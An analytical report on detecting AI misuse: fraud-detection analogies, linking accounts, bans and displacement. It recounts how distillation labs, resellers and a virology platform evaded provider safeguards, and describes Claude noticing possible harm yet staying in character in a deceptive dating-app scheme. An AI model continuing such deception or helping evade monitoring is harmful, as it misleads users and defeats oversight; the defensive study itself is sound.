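*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for a model to adapt between retrainings. The system at Microsoft tracked recent fraud rates over a short and a long period and gave them to the model as additional signals. If fraudsters suddenly target one product, its recent fraud rate rises, and the model can give purchases of it higher fraud scores. In tests on several businesses, this model separated fraud from honest purchases better than one trained on the same data without the extra signals. An AI provider could similarly track the recent share of confirmed abuse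 among accounts that use a particular phone carrier or payment method.

Updating the detector quickly matters more against adversaries who automate their own adaptation, like the state-linked group that used AI to rework its malware whenever security products detected it.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Retraining a detector requires labels, which are records of which past cases were abuse. In card fraud, many labels come from chargebacks, which are payments the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them. Mao and colleagues note that a chargeback can take weeks or months to reach the merchant. A human reviewer can label a payment within minutes or hours, but can look at far fewer payments.

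Labels that arrive late make recent results look too good. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent every month, and half of the chargebacks arrive within a month. The latest month's payments will then appear to have a fraud rate of 0.5%, and the team may conclude that a new detector has cut fraud in half. The team should compare that rate with the rate it measured for earlier months' payments when they were just as recent.

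Late labels also keep the detector out of date. If chargebacks take six weeks to arrive and a group changes its method every four weeks, a model that learns only from chargebacks will learn each method after the group has abandoned it. Tax and colleagues describe one solution, which is to train one model on investigators' quick findings and another on the slower reports from outside.

AI misuse seldom produces anything like a chargeback. Someone who receives a scam email can report it, but usually can't tell whether an AI wrote it, let alone which company's model or whose account was used. The provider gets some tips from outside but relies mainly on its own reviewers and investigators. They mostly look at accounts the detector has already flagged, so they learn much less about the ones it misses.

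Retraining can make this worse. In the earlier example, the detector missed 550 of the 1,000 malicious accounts after the adversaries adapted. If the team labels every unflagged account as honest, the new model will learn to treat the behavior of those 550 accounts as harmless.

Random audits can correct some of these labels, but they are an inefficient way to find misuse. If one account in every 10,000 is malicious, a reviewer would have to check about 10,000 random accounts to find one. Tax and colleagues discuss methods that put more effort into cases where the model is uncertain. A provider could use most of its extra reviews on accounts just below the threshold and choose the rest at random, in case a new kind of misuse gets very low scores.

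AI providers have one advantage over online shops in checking whether they were right to block something. When a shop blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow, so the shop may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Some companies approve a small share of payments regardless of their scores, and accept the fraud that gets through, to learn how often the payments their detector would have blocked are fraudulent. An AI provider can block a harmful answer and still have a reviewer read the request afterwards. The reviewer can't always tell from the request what the user intended, and can read it only if the provider has kept a copy, so this doesn't work for customers whose contracts rule out data retention.

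## Link the accounts that belong to one operation

Setting thresholds and labeling past cases still means judging accounts one at a time, and some operations spread their work so thinly that no single account would reach a sensible threshold. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking operators were trying to develop malware. Each account seems to have had its own job, such as converting Chrome browser extensions to work in Safari or setting up a VPN on Windows servers, and plenty of honest developers ask for help with both. The accounts looked much odder as a group because many were active in the same narrow time windows and their work overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had already described.

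### A deception outside the conversation

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. The apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users for messages beyond a quota. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do things Claude couldn't, such as live video calls.

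No single exchange revealed the deception. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and users of an honest app of that kind know they are talking to software. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude raised the possibility of harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

A stricter classifier would have had trouble here, because blocking these messages would also have meant blocking honest companion apps. The evidence was in the advertising for the studio's apps, the payment system and the number of accounts doing the same thing. Other AI companies had some of this evidence, since the studio used one outside model to make profile pictures and another to suggest replies to its paid workers.

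### Scale, connections and outliers

Officials described three signs of organized fraud to GAO (scale, connections and outliers), and a team can see the first two only by comparing records. The comparison can be as simple as counting how often each email address appears. When GAO reviewed a sample of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payments, it found an email address associated with over 2,000 other payments. The program covered at most about 84 weeks of unemployment, so if these were all weekly payments from that program, the address must have been used for at least 24 claimants. Each payment could have looked normal by itself, but a team that counted addresses would have sent the whole set to an investigator, who could find out whether the address belonged to a fraud ring or, say, to a charity that filed claims for people without email.

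However, a state can't count claims that it never sees. The Integrity Data Hub, run by the national association of state workforce agencies, compares claims across states and looks for shared bank accounts, email addresses and other details. In GAO's survey, 23 of the 48 agencies that replied were using it in April 2020. The hub can match claims between two states only if both take part, so it could compare only 253 of the 1,128 possible pairs among the 48 agencies, or 22%. At the peak, 40 of the agencies took part, which tripled the number of pairs and raised the share to 69%. By 2024, all states and territories had joined.

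### Inside a staged-collision ring

Motor insurers have a harder version of this problem because people who stage a crash have good reason to look like strangers. Transport Topics' *2 Attorneys Convicted in Louisiana Staged-Crash Scheme* describes a New Orleans scheme that ran from December 2011 to December 2024. Drivers known as "slammers" deliberately hit other vehicles, preferably 18-wheel trucks, which must carry large insurance policies.

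According to Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys in Staged Collision*, the scheme also used "spotters" to drive the slammers away and recruiters to bring in new passengers. Lawyers then sued on the passengers' behalf and often encouraged them to have neck and back surgery they didn't need, because higher medical costs meant a larger settlement. A jury convicted two of the lawyers in March 2026, and prosecutors have charged 63 people in all, according to U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys in Staged Collision* (2026). Claims Journal's *New York Arrests 16 in Crackdown on Staged Insurance Crashes* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people were arrested that October, accused of staging crashes and faking injuries to collect nearly $500,000.

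The insurer of one of these trucks would have seen a crash, injured passengers, medical bills and a lawsuit. The truck driver was a genuine victim, the slammer had left, and the passengers may never have made a claim before. The lawyers' and doctors' names were the most likely to repeat across claims, but a busy injury lawyer also appears in many honest ones.

Network analysis looks for combinations of repeated details. The software represents each claim, driver, vehicle, doctor and lawyer as a point, and draws lines from each claim to the people and vehicles involved in it. Two passengers who have never met may share a lawyer by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation if they also share a clinic and a phone number, and their cars belonged to the same person.

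### What the network adds

*An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis* (Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec, 2011) tested this on 1,561 collisions in Slovenia between 1999 and 2008, which involved 3,451 people. The system used only police records. It first picked out parts of the network with a suspicious shape, such as loops of people who repeatedly crashed into each other, and then scored the people in those parts.

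In the simplest version, a person's score is the sum of the scores of their collisions, and a collision's score is the sum of the scores of the people in it. Suppose every collision starts at 1. Someone who has been in four collisions then scores 4, and in the next round a collision between two such people scores 8. A collision between two people who have been in no others scores 2. The better versions also adjusted for how many collisions each person had been in and used factors set by an insurance expert, such as children in the car, which lowered suspicion.

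The researchers knew whether 211 of the people were fraudsters. The system flagged 41 of the 46 fraudsters (89%) and 22 of the 165 others (13%). It ranked a random fraudster as more suspicious than a random honest person about 92% of the time. Standard methods that used the same records without the network did so at most 86% of the time, even though the researchers trained them on known cases, which the network system didn't need.

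These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the people they were testing, and they had removed almost all isolated collisions from the test. Fraudsters also made up 22% of the test group, while the paper cites estimates that imply organized fraud in at most 4% of collisions. If 4% of the people in an insurer's files belonged to rings and the error rates stayed the same, only 22% of flags would be correct, compared with 65% in the test. Šubelj and colleagues say that an investigator has to make the final decision.

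Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, used a much larger network, with a couple of million claims of all kinds from one insurer. They started with claims that investigators had found to be fraudulent in the first five years, spread suspicion scores from those to other claims through the network, and tried to predict which motor claims would prove fraudulent in the sixth. Their model ranked a fraudulent claim above another claim 66% of the time when it used only details of the claim and the policyholder, and 79% of the time when they added the network. Adding the network also raised the share of known fraud in the top-ranked tenth of claims from about 4% to about 7%.

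This study has a weakness that an AI provider would share. The insurer investigated fewer than 1% of claims, and it chose them partly by whether anyone involved was connected to an earlier fraud. If investigators look mainly at people connected to known fraud, they will find new fraud mainly among those people, and the network will seem more informative than it is. The random audits described in the last section would show how much fraud has no connection to any known case.

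### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public description of account linking at an AI company. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence of who was responsible |
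| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

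(Request metadata is the technical information sent along with a request's text.) Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days that would be about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each.

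Anthropic gave enough detail about four later campaigns to calculate a daily rate. Zhipu and Xiaomi are also Chinese companies that develop AI models. In this campaign, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
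| Zhipu, 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, at least until they bought more accounts, but it would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot. Any limit low enough to catch an account making six requests a day would be too strict for honest users.

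The content of requests is a better clue, but only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request isn't suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain innocently. A company might run the same prompt on 50,000 documents, but it would normally do so from one account.

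Google Threat Intelligence Group found a similar pattern in a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time, so this kind of comparison doesn't have to wait for a monthly review. Google doesn't say how many accounts were involved.

Timing can link accounts too. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest users also try a new model on its first day, so a switch proves nothing about one account, though it is more informative when a group of accounts that already look alike all make it.

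### Same operator, or which operator?

Evidence that accounts belong together may not show who runs them. A shared payment card suggests that two accounts have the same operator, but not whether that operator works for DeepSeek. Metadata that leads to named researchers is evidence that their laboratory is involved. Timing that fits a company's product plans is weak evidence by itself, since AI companies tend to work on the same things at the same time.

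Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. But it described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust, and it used the same announcement to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The cases where other companies had seen the same actors are more persuasive, but Anthropic doesn't say which those were.

A monitoring team can usually ban the accounts without knowing who runs them, as long as it has good evidence that they form one operation and that the operation broke the rules. Attribution becomes useful later, when the team wants to predict what the group will target next or take legal action. Anthropic says it now tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organization, because that lets it act against the whole campaign instead of one account at a time.

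### When one account has many users

Resellers make linking harder because they put unrelated people behind the same account. One reseller network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. If each account sent 100 requests, 10 of them for distillation, a reviewer who opened one account would see mostly ordinary work. Across 20,000 accounts, though, there would be 200,000 distillation requests, and software that groups similar requests could find them without judging any account as a whole.

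The reseller's relay mentioned earlier, which served more than a dozen customers, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer, a scientist, spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The shared proxies were good evidence about the reseller but almost none about the scientist. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assumed that everyone using an account worked for the same company would have mistaken three companies for one.

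Payment details and internet addresses can show which accounts a reseller controls, and the provider can ban those accounts for unauthorized resale regardless of what the customers were doing. To find out what a particular customer was doing, the team has to sort the requests by customer, using their subject, language, time of day and writing style. Sorting them this way is much less certain than linking the accounts to the reseller, and the team shouldn't hold one customer responsible for another's requests.

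### Links between innocent people

Shared details also connect people who have done nothing wrong. Families share payment cards, students share a campus network, and everyone who uses the same VPN server appears to have the same IP address. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion possible pairs, so a rule that wrongly linked one pair in a billion would still produce 50,000 false links.

The insurance data give some idea of which links to trust. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues looked at pairs of investigated claims that had two parties in common. When both parties were people, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of pairs. When one was a company, such as a garage, both claims were fraudulent in only 33% of pairs and honest in 37%. One expert who assessed damage for the insurer had worked on 125,951 claims, so almost any two claims might share that expert by chance.

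Their method allows for this by weakening links through busy parties. Other things being equal, the suspicion that passes from one claim to another through a shared party is proportional to:

1 ÷ d

where d is the number of claims in which the party appears. A person involved in two claims passes on half, while a garage with 500 claims passes on 1/500, which is 250 times less. An AI provider could weight its links in the same way. A card that pays for two accounts would then count for a lot, and a university address with 5,000 accounts for next to nothing.

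Long chains of links are even less reliable. Known fraud was about 1.7 times as common among claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim as among claims that shared a party with an honest one. One link further out, the difference almost disappeared. Šubelj and colleagues likewise found that their results got worse if they let suspicion spread for too many rounds. If every honest account has chance links to 20 others, following links three steps out from one banned account could reach more than 8,000 accounts.

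The evidence supports following direct links from a known bad account, giving the most weight to rare details, and looking for at least two kinds of link that don't depend on each other. A shared card and the same unusual prompt count as two clues, but a shared billing address adds little to a shared card because the two usually come together. If the links are suggestive but not conclusive, the provider can ask for an identity check before banning anyone.

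### Groups that avoid sharing

A group that realizes shared details expose its accounts can stop reusing those details. GAO describes fraud groups that used VPNs to hide their location and shell companies to hide their owners. Alibaba's operators used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. The dating-app studio gave parts of its code different names in each app to defeat the similarity checks app stores use to link apps. Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation.

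Linking is still useful because separate details for each account cost money. A group that used to run 100 accounts on one payment card now needs 100 cards, which raises the price of each account. But the price may not rise much if a reseller already has the cards, and the groups that linking catches will increasingly be the careless ones.

The purpose of an operation is harder to disguise than its payment details. A laboratory that wants 3 million examples of Claude writing code has to ask for code about 3 million times. It can vary the wording and timing, but if it varies the subject too much, it won't get the training data it wants. Likewise, a ring that stages crashes needs passengers, injuries and someone to file the claims. Links based on what a group wants should therefore last longer than links based on addresses, but the provider has to see the content to make them.

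Some customers' contracts prevent that. In one of the biological cases from September, a platform that served dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which hid the scientists' questions. Its developers also used Claude outside that channel, through resellers and fake accounts, to build the platform. In a case like this, the team has only the records the contract allows, such as payment details and volume, and a careful group will have disguised those. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires at least some data retention. If the contract allowed them, short records like those suggested earlier for suspected tests would let the team compare accounts to some extent.

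### Connecting what different organizations know

A group that uses several programs, insurers or AI companies leaves part of the evidence with each. Sharing that evidence can be slow. One US oversight agency told GAO that it needed almost 70 agreements to get the data for its job. Officials elsewhere said the data they received was out of date by the time they had cleaned it. One state agency said that state and federal law prevented it from sharing information about all the services a person used.

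A central body reduces the number of agreements needed. Seventy organizations would need 2,415 agreements to connect every pair, but only 70 to connect each one to a hub. During the pandemic, federal inspectors general set up the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence, which looked for groups that had drawn money from several relief programs. By January 2025 it had supported more than 1,000 investigations involving over 23,000 people and an estimated $2.4 billion in losses. That averages about 23 people per investigation, so much of the work probably concerned groups. The $2.4 billion is less than 1% of the $300 billion lost in the largest programs, and GAO doesn't say how much of the $2.4 billion investigators would have found without the center.

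Private organizations can take part too. The UK's National Fraud Initiative compares data from over 1,100 public and private bodies. Motor insurers have joint organizations, such as the Insurance Fraud Bureau in the UK and the National Insurance Crime Bureau in the US, that look for rings across many companies' claims. A ring that hits trucks from 30 companies may make only one or two claims against each insurer, so a joint organization may be the only one able to notice it.

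AI companies have begun to do something similar. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. One of Zhipu's campaigns showed why this sharing is needed. Zhipu was collecting answers on cybersecurity from another American company's model and using Claude mainly to grade them, so Anthropic's records contained evidence of an attack on a competitor.

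Published reports also help, and they don't require an agreement. OpenAI used an Anthropic report to link an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. In another case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account matched one that security researchers had reported as a source of phishing messages. But a group can also read a public report about itself and learn which details to change, so companies may prefer to exchange the most useful details privately.

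Privacy limits what companies can exchange. A company can share a hash, which is a scrambled version of an email address or phone number. Another company is meant to be able to identify the original only if it already has it. Hashing protects phone numbers poorly, because anyone with the shared hashes can hash every possible number and look for matches. Conversations are far more sensitive, and companies can usually do without them. A description of the repeated prompt, along with the dates and network addresses, would often be enough to start a search.

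The other limit is uncertainty about antitrust rules, which still restricts how much the companies share, according to Particle News' *US AI Rivals Join Forces to Block Chinese Model Copying*, a summary of press coverage. Telling a competitor that an address belongs to a network of fake accounts seems easier to defend than agreeing with that competitor on which customers to refuse.

Keeping to that distinction also limits the harm from mistakes. Suppose one company mistakes a small security firm for part of a ring and passes its details to three others. If those three ban the firm automatically, it loses access to most of the leading models at once, and they can't explain why because they never saw the evidence. If they instead treat the details as a reason to check their own records, there is a good chance the mistake won't spread beyond the first company.

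## Remove an operation and track where it goes

Once a monitoring team has linked an operation's accounts, it can ban them all at once. This usually does the group more damage than banning them one by one, but the group may return with new accounts, switch to another of the provider's models or move to a competitor. The team therefore needs to estimate how fast groups recover and how much of the harm moves elsewhere.

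### Banning accounts one by one or all at once

Suppose a group wants to run 5,000 accounts and can open 250 new ones a day. If the provider bans 250 a day as it notices them, the group replaces them just as quickly and stays at 5,000. If the provider bans all 5,000 on one day, the group needs 20 days to rebuild. During that time it has on average half the accounts it wants, so it loses 50,000 account-days of use. Both approaches take 5,000 bans over the 20 days.

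With frequent small bans, the group also keeps learning what the detector catches. After one large removal, the group knows only that something linked the accounts.

The advantage shrinks if the group has accounts in reserve. With 5,000 spare accounts, it could be back at full strength the same day. The team would have to find the reserve before acting, which is hard because unused accounts leave few traces.

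### Several million fake Twitter accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and, with Twitter's permission, bought about 121,000 accounts from them. They used these accounts to identify the patterns each seller's software left during registration. Then they searched a year of Twitter sign-ups for the same patterns and found several million more accounts. Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of all the accounts these sellers had registered, including those they hadn't sold yet.

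The removal hurt the sellers because they kept months of stock. Right afterward, the researchers placed new orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One seller explained, "All of the stock got suspended", and another announced on its website that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, only 54% of a new batch of 6,879 accounts arrived suspended.

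After the removal, if buyers also had to pay for accounts that didn't work, each working account cost them ten times the list price at first and still more than twice the list price two weeks later. Sellers took no longer to deliver and list prices barely moved, so someone who watched only list prices would have concluded that the removal had failed.

The sellers probably recovered because Twitter had removed their old accounts without yet blocking new ones. At the time of the study, the researchers were still working with Twitter to build their detector into the sign-up process. An AI provider that removes a network should have a sign-up check ready the same day, or it will mostly be removing accounts that the network can replace. It will also have to keep updating the check. Several of the Twitter sellers changed their registration patterns at about the same time, perhaps because they used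 the same software, so a single update to that software may have helped many of them at once.

A large removal can also suspend many legitimate accounts by mistake. Twitter suspended the accounts in batches of ten thousand, then a hundred thousand, then all the rest, while tracking how many owners asked for their accounts back. Only 0.08% did, and Twitter judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. As the Michigan and California cases showed, a low appeal rate is weak evidence that few decisions were wrong. The researchers had better evidence because they checked thousands of the matching accounts by hand beforehand and found that almost all were fraudulent. Suspending accounts in batches limits the damage from a mistake, but it also warns the sellers. Checking a random sample by hand before banning anyone avoids that problem.

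### What happened after Anthropic's bans

Alibaba's distillation campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. It doesn't say when it banned the first pool or how much traffic Alibaba lost in the move, so we can't tell how much the ban achieved.

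Delaying the ban might have given investigators time to find the second pool. If the campaign ran throughout those three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate, another week would have given Alibaba roughly 11.5 million more answers, or 8% of the total.

Bans have not deterred the laboratories for long, either. All three that Anthropic accused in February appear again in its September report. The February disclosure attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which then accounted for more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but there is no sign in these numbers that the earlier bans deterred DeepSeek.

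In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of the virology platform described earlier, a service for life scientists, and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator recovered just as fast, returning within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through services that don't retain data. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other, more permissive models. Research on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous appears to have continued, with Claude helping to edit some of the results.

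The ban probably didn't cause the move to other models. Before the ban, the developers had already started using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, because their customers disliked being blocked. Anthropic's classifier had also blocked every exchange connected with the grant application that started the investigation. The operator replaced the banned accounts easily, but seems to have found it easier to switch models than to beat the classifier. In this case, blocking the dangerous requests had a more lasting effect than banning the people who sent them.

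A ban also doesn't disable what a group has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's development work on Claude but left the platform running. A weapons group in Yemen had already built simulation software that works offline. A fast ban matters most when a group needs the model only until it has finished building something. The dating-app studio, by contrast, needed a model for every message its personas sent, so a ban at any point would have interrupted its business, at least until it connected another model.

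### Takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

Anthropic's cases show that banned groups come back, but not how much misuse the bans prevented. There is better data on websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Police have seized groups of these sites several times, and researchers have counted attacks before and after the seizures.

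*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the most extensive of these operations up to that point. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 services, about half of those then running. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours, and the rest never did. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 services, and all 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had already returned once, so the second round mostly hit operators who had shown they wouldn't give up easily.

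The services that returned after the first round drew 80% to 90% less traffic to their new sites than to their old ones. Yet the total number of attacks fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. The two largest services survived both rounds, and new small ones helped to fill the gap. A team that tracked only the seized services would have seen a lasting success and missed the recovery in attacks.

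Even that break may owe something to the calendar, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, measured the effect of earlier actions between 2014 and 2019.

| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large hacking forum closes its attack-for-hire section, October 2016 | Fell | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | Fell by a third | At least 10 weeks (Collier and colleagues) or about six (Vu and colleagues) |
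| First round of seizures, December 2022 | Fell by 20% to 40% | At most about six weeks |
| Second round of seizures, May 2023 | No clear change | Not applicable |

The two research teams disagree about how long the 2018 effect lasted, although some of the same people worked on both studies. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from network operators and also found only a temporary reduction. On this evidence, it seems fair to expect a successful takedown to reduce attacks for one to three months. A 30% drop that lasts six weeks prevents about 13 days' worth of attacks at the normal rate.

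One of the services seized in 2018 had registered a spare web address beforehand. According to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), the site at that address was among the world's million most popular within three days. The spare address served the same purpose as Alibaba's second pool of accounts. The seizures did not remove the misconfigured machines that the services used to amplify their attacks.

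The longest effect in the table came from closing a place where sellers found customers. This is only one case, but it suggests that AI providers should try to get resellers' advertisements removed as well as banning their accounts. Vu and colleagues also describe a 2018 campaign aimed at customers, in which UK police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. AI providers could similarly warn people who buy resold access that the reseller may be saving and selling their conversations, which Anthropic found some resellers do.

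Warnings and takedowns probably work best on casual users. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study by Vu and colleagues, argues that it would be a win in itself if only committed criminals still used booter services. An AI provider could reasonably see deterring spammers and curious amateurs as a win too, but the users who remain will be the ones it worries about most.

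### Chip cards and the growth of online shopping

Payment card fraud is an example of displacement. A card's magnetic stripe always holds the same data, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes counterfeits much less useful in shops with chip readers. The chip doesn't protect online purchases where the buyer types in the card number.

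US shops adopted chip readers in large numbers from 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, which are mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

It is tempting to conclude that the criminals simply moved online. But people were also shopping online more, so remote fraud would have risen even if no criminal had changed methods. A rough way to separate the two is to ask how much fraud there would have been if it had only kept pace with spending:

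excess fraud = F₁ − F₀ × (S₁ ÷ S₀)

Here F₀ and F₁ are remote fraud before and after the change, and S₀ and S₁ are remote spending. If remote spending grew by 15%, remote fraud would have reached $3.91 billion anyway, which leaves an excess of $0.66 billion. That is 86% of the $0.77 billion fall in fraud in shops. If spending grew by 25%, the excess would be $0.32 billion, or 42% of the fall. Some of the excess could have other causes, such as a large theft of card numbers.

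In the UK, by contrast, fraud on purchases made without the card present grew more slowly than online shopping, even though UK shops switched to chip cards in the middle of the period. APACS, then the trade body for UK payments, reported in 2009 that losses from this fraud had risen by 350% since 2000, while online shopping had grown by 1,077%. However, the losses include phone and mail orders, and online shops probably improved their defenses over those eight years, so the figures could hide a shift of fraud from shops to the internet. Some criminals instead used copied UK cards abroad, in countries whose machines still read the magnetic stripe.

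An AI provider should make the same correction before it decides that misuse has moved. Suppose it adds a strong classifier to its newest model, and confirmed misuse of an older model then rises by 30%. If total use of the older model also rose by 30%, perhaps because of a price cut, the rise in misuse is not evidence that misuse moved there from the newest model.

### How much crime moves?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades and have found less of it than one might expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. Researchers found displacement in 26% of the observations where they looked for it. In 27%, they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. When crime moved to another area,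 the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the original one.

Some displacement appeared in 26% of observations. That figure doesn't measure how much crime moved, so it doesn't imply that a quarter of a provider's misuse will go elsewhere.

GAO, in apparent contrast, reports that organized groups quickly move to other schemes and programs when someone detects their current fraud or when they see more money elsewhere. GAO doesn't say how often this happens, and some groups would have moved for the money without being caught.

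Both findings can be true. The reviews count all the crime in an area, so their results also reflect people who gave up when crime became harder, while GAO describes groups that kept operating. Anyone still abusing a service after several bans is by definition persistent, so a provider that studies only those cases will overestimate how much of its misuse moves rather than stops.

Still, AI misuse probably moves more easily than street crime. A burglar who tries another town has to travel and learn the area, but a programmer can often switch to another AI model by changing a few settings. The virology platform already had the alternative model built in. The two kinds of evidence point fairly clearly in this direction, but I don't think they justify putting a number on the difference.

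### When the alternative is a weaker model

A move to another model can still reduce harm if the other model is less useful. Let B be the harm that would have happened without the safeguard, d the share of blocked activity that moves elsewhere, and h how harmful that activity is in its new place compared with the old one. Then:

harm prevented = B × (1 − d × h)

If 80% of the activity moves to a model that is half as useful to the group, the safeguard prevents 60% of the harm. If the other model is just as useful, the safeguard prevents only 20%, because some people give up.

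Zhipu's search for training data on cybersecurity shows why h is hard to estimate. Zhipu first tried to collect answers from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled enough of the results that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

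This was a success for Anthropic, since Zhipu failed to get what it wanted from Fable. Whether it benefited anyone else depends on how much Zhipu learned from the other company's model, which Anthropic doesn't report. If that model was about as good as Fable at cybersecurity, h was close to 1 and the safeguard prevented little harm overall. The case also suggests that a provider should protect its older models almost as well as its newest, unless they are too weak to matter.

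The bird-flu researcher described earlier is a more encouraging example, because the weak models that Anthropic's classifiers left available gave little help. The researcher also stayed on Claude, so Anthropic could see what happened next. When a user moves to a competitor, the original provider can no longer see what they do, and a weaker model with no monitoring may be worse than a stronger one where investigators can still intervene.

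### Open-weight models and resold access

The alternative may also be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its users have no account to lose, and the developer can't see their requests. Any safeguards have to be in the model itself, and a determined user may be able to get around them.

Evidence is growing that attackers use such models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials who wrote the post as saying that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The tools were meant for testing an organization's own defenses.

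Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He described older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attackers gave an agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

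This shows that attackers have alternatives to the leading commercial models, but not that bans pushed them to those alternatives. The quotations don't indicate how many of the attackers had ever used a commercial model, or how many used open models rather than resold access. Some may have chosen open models simply because they were cheap.

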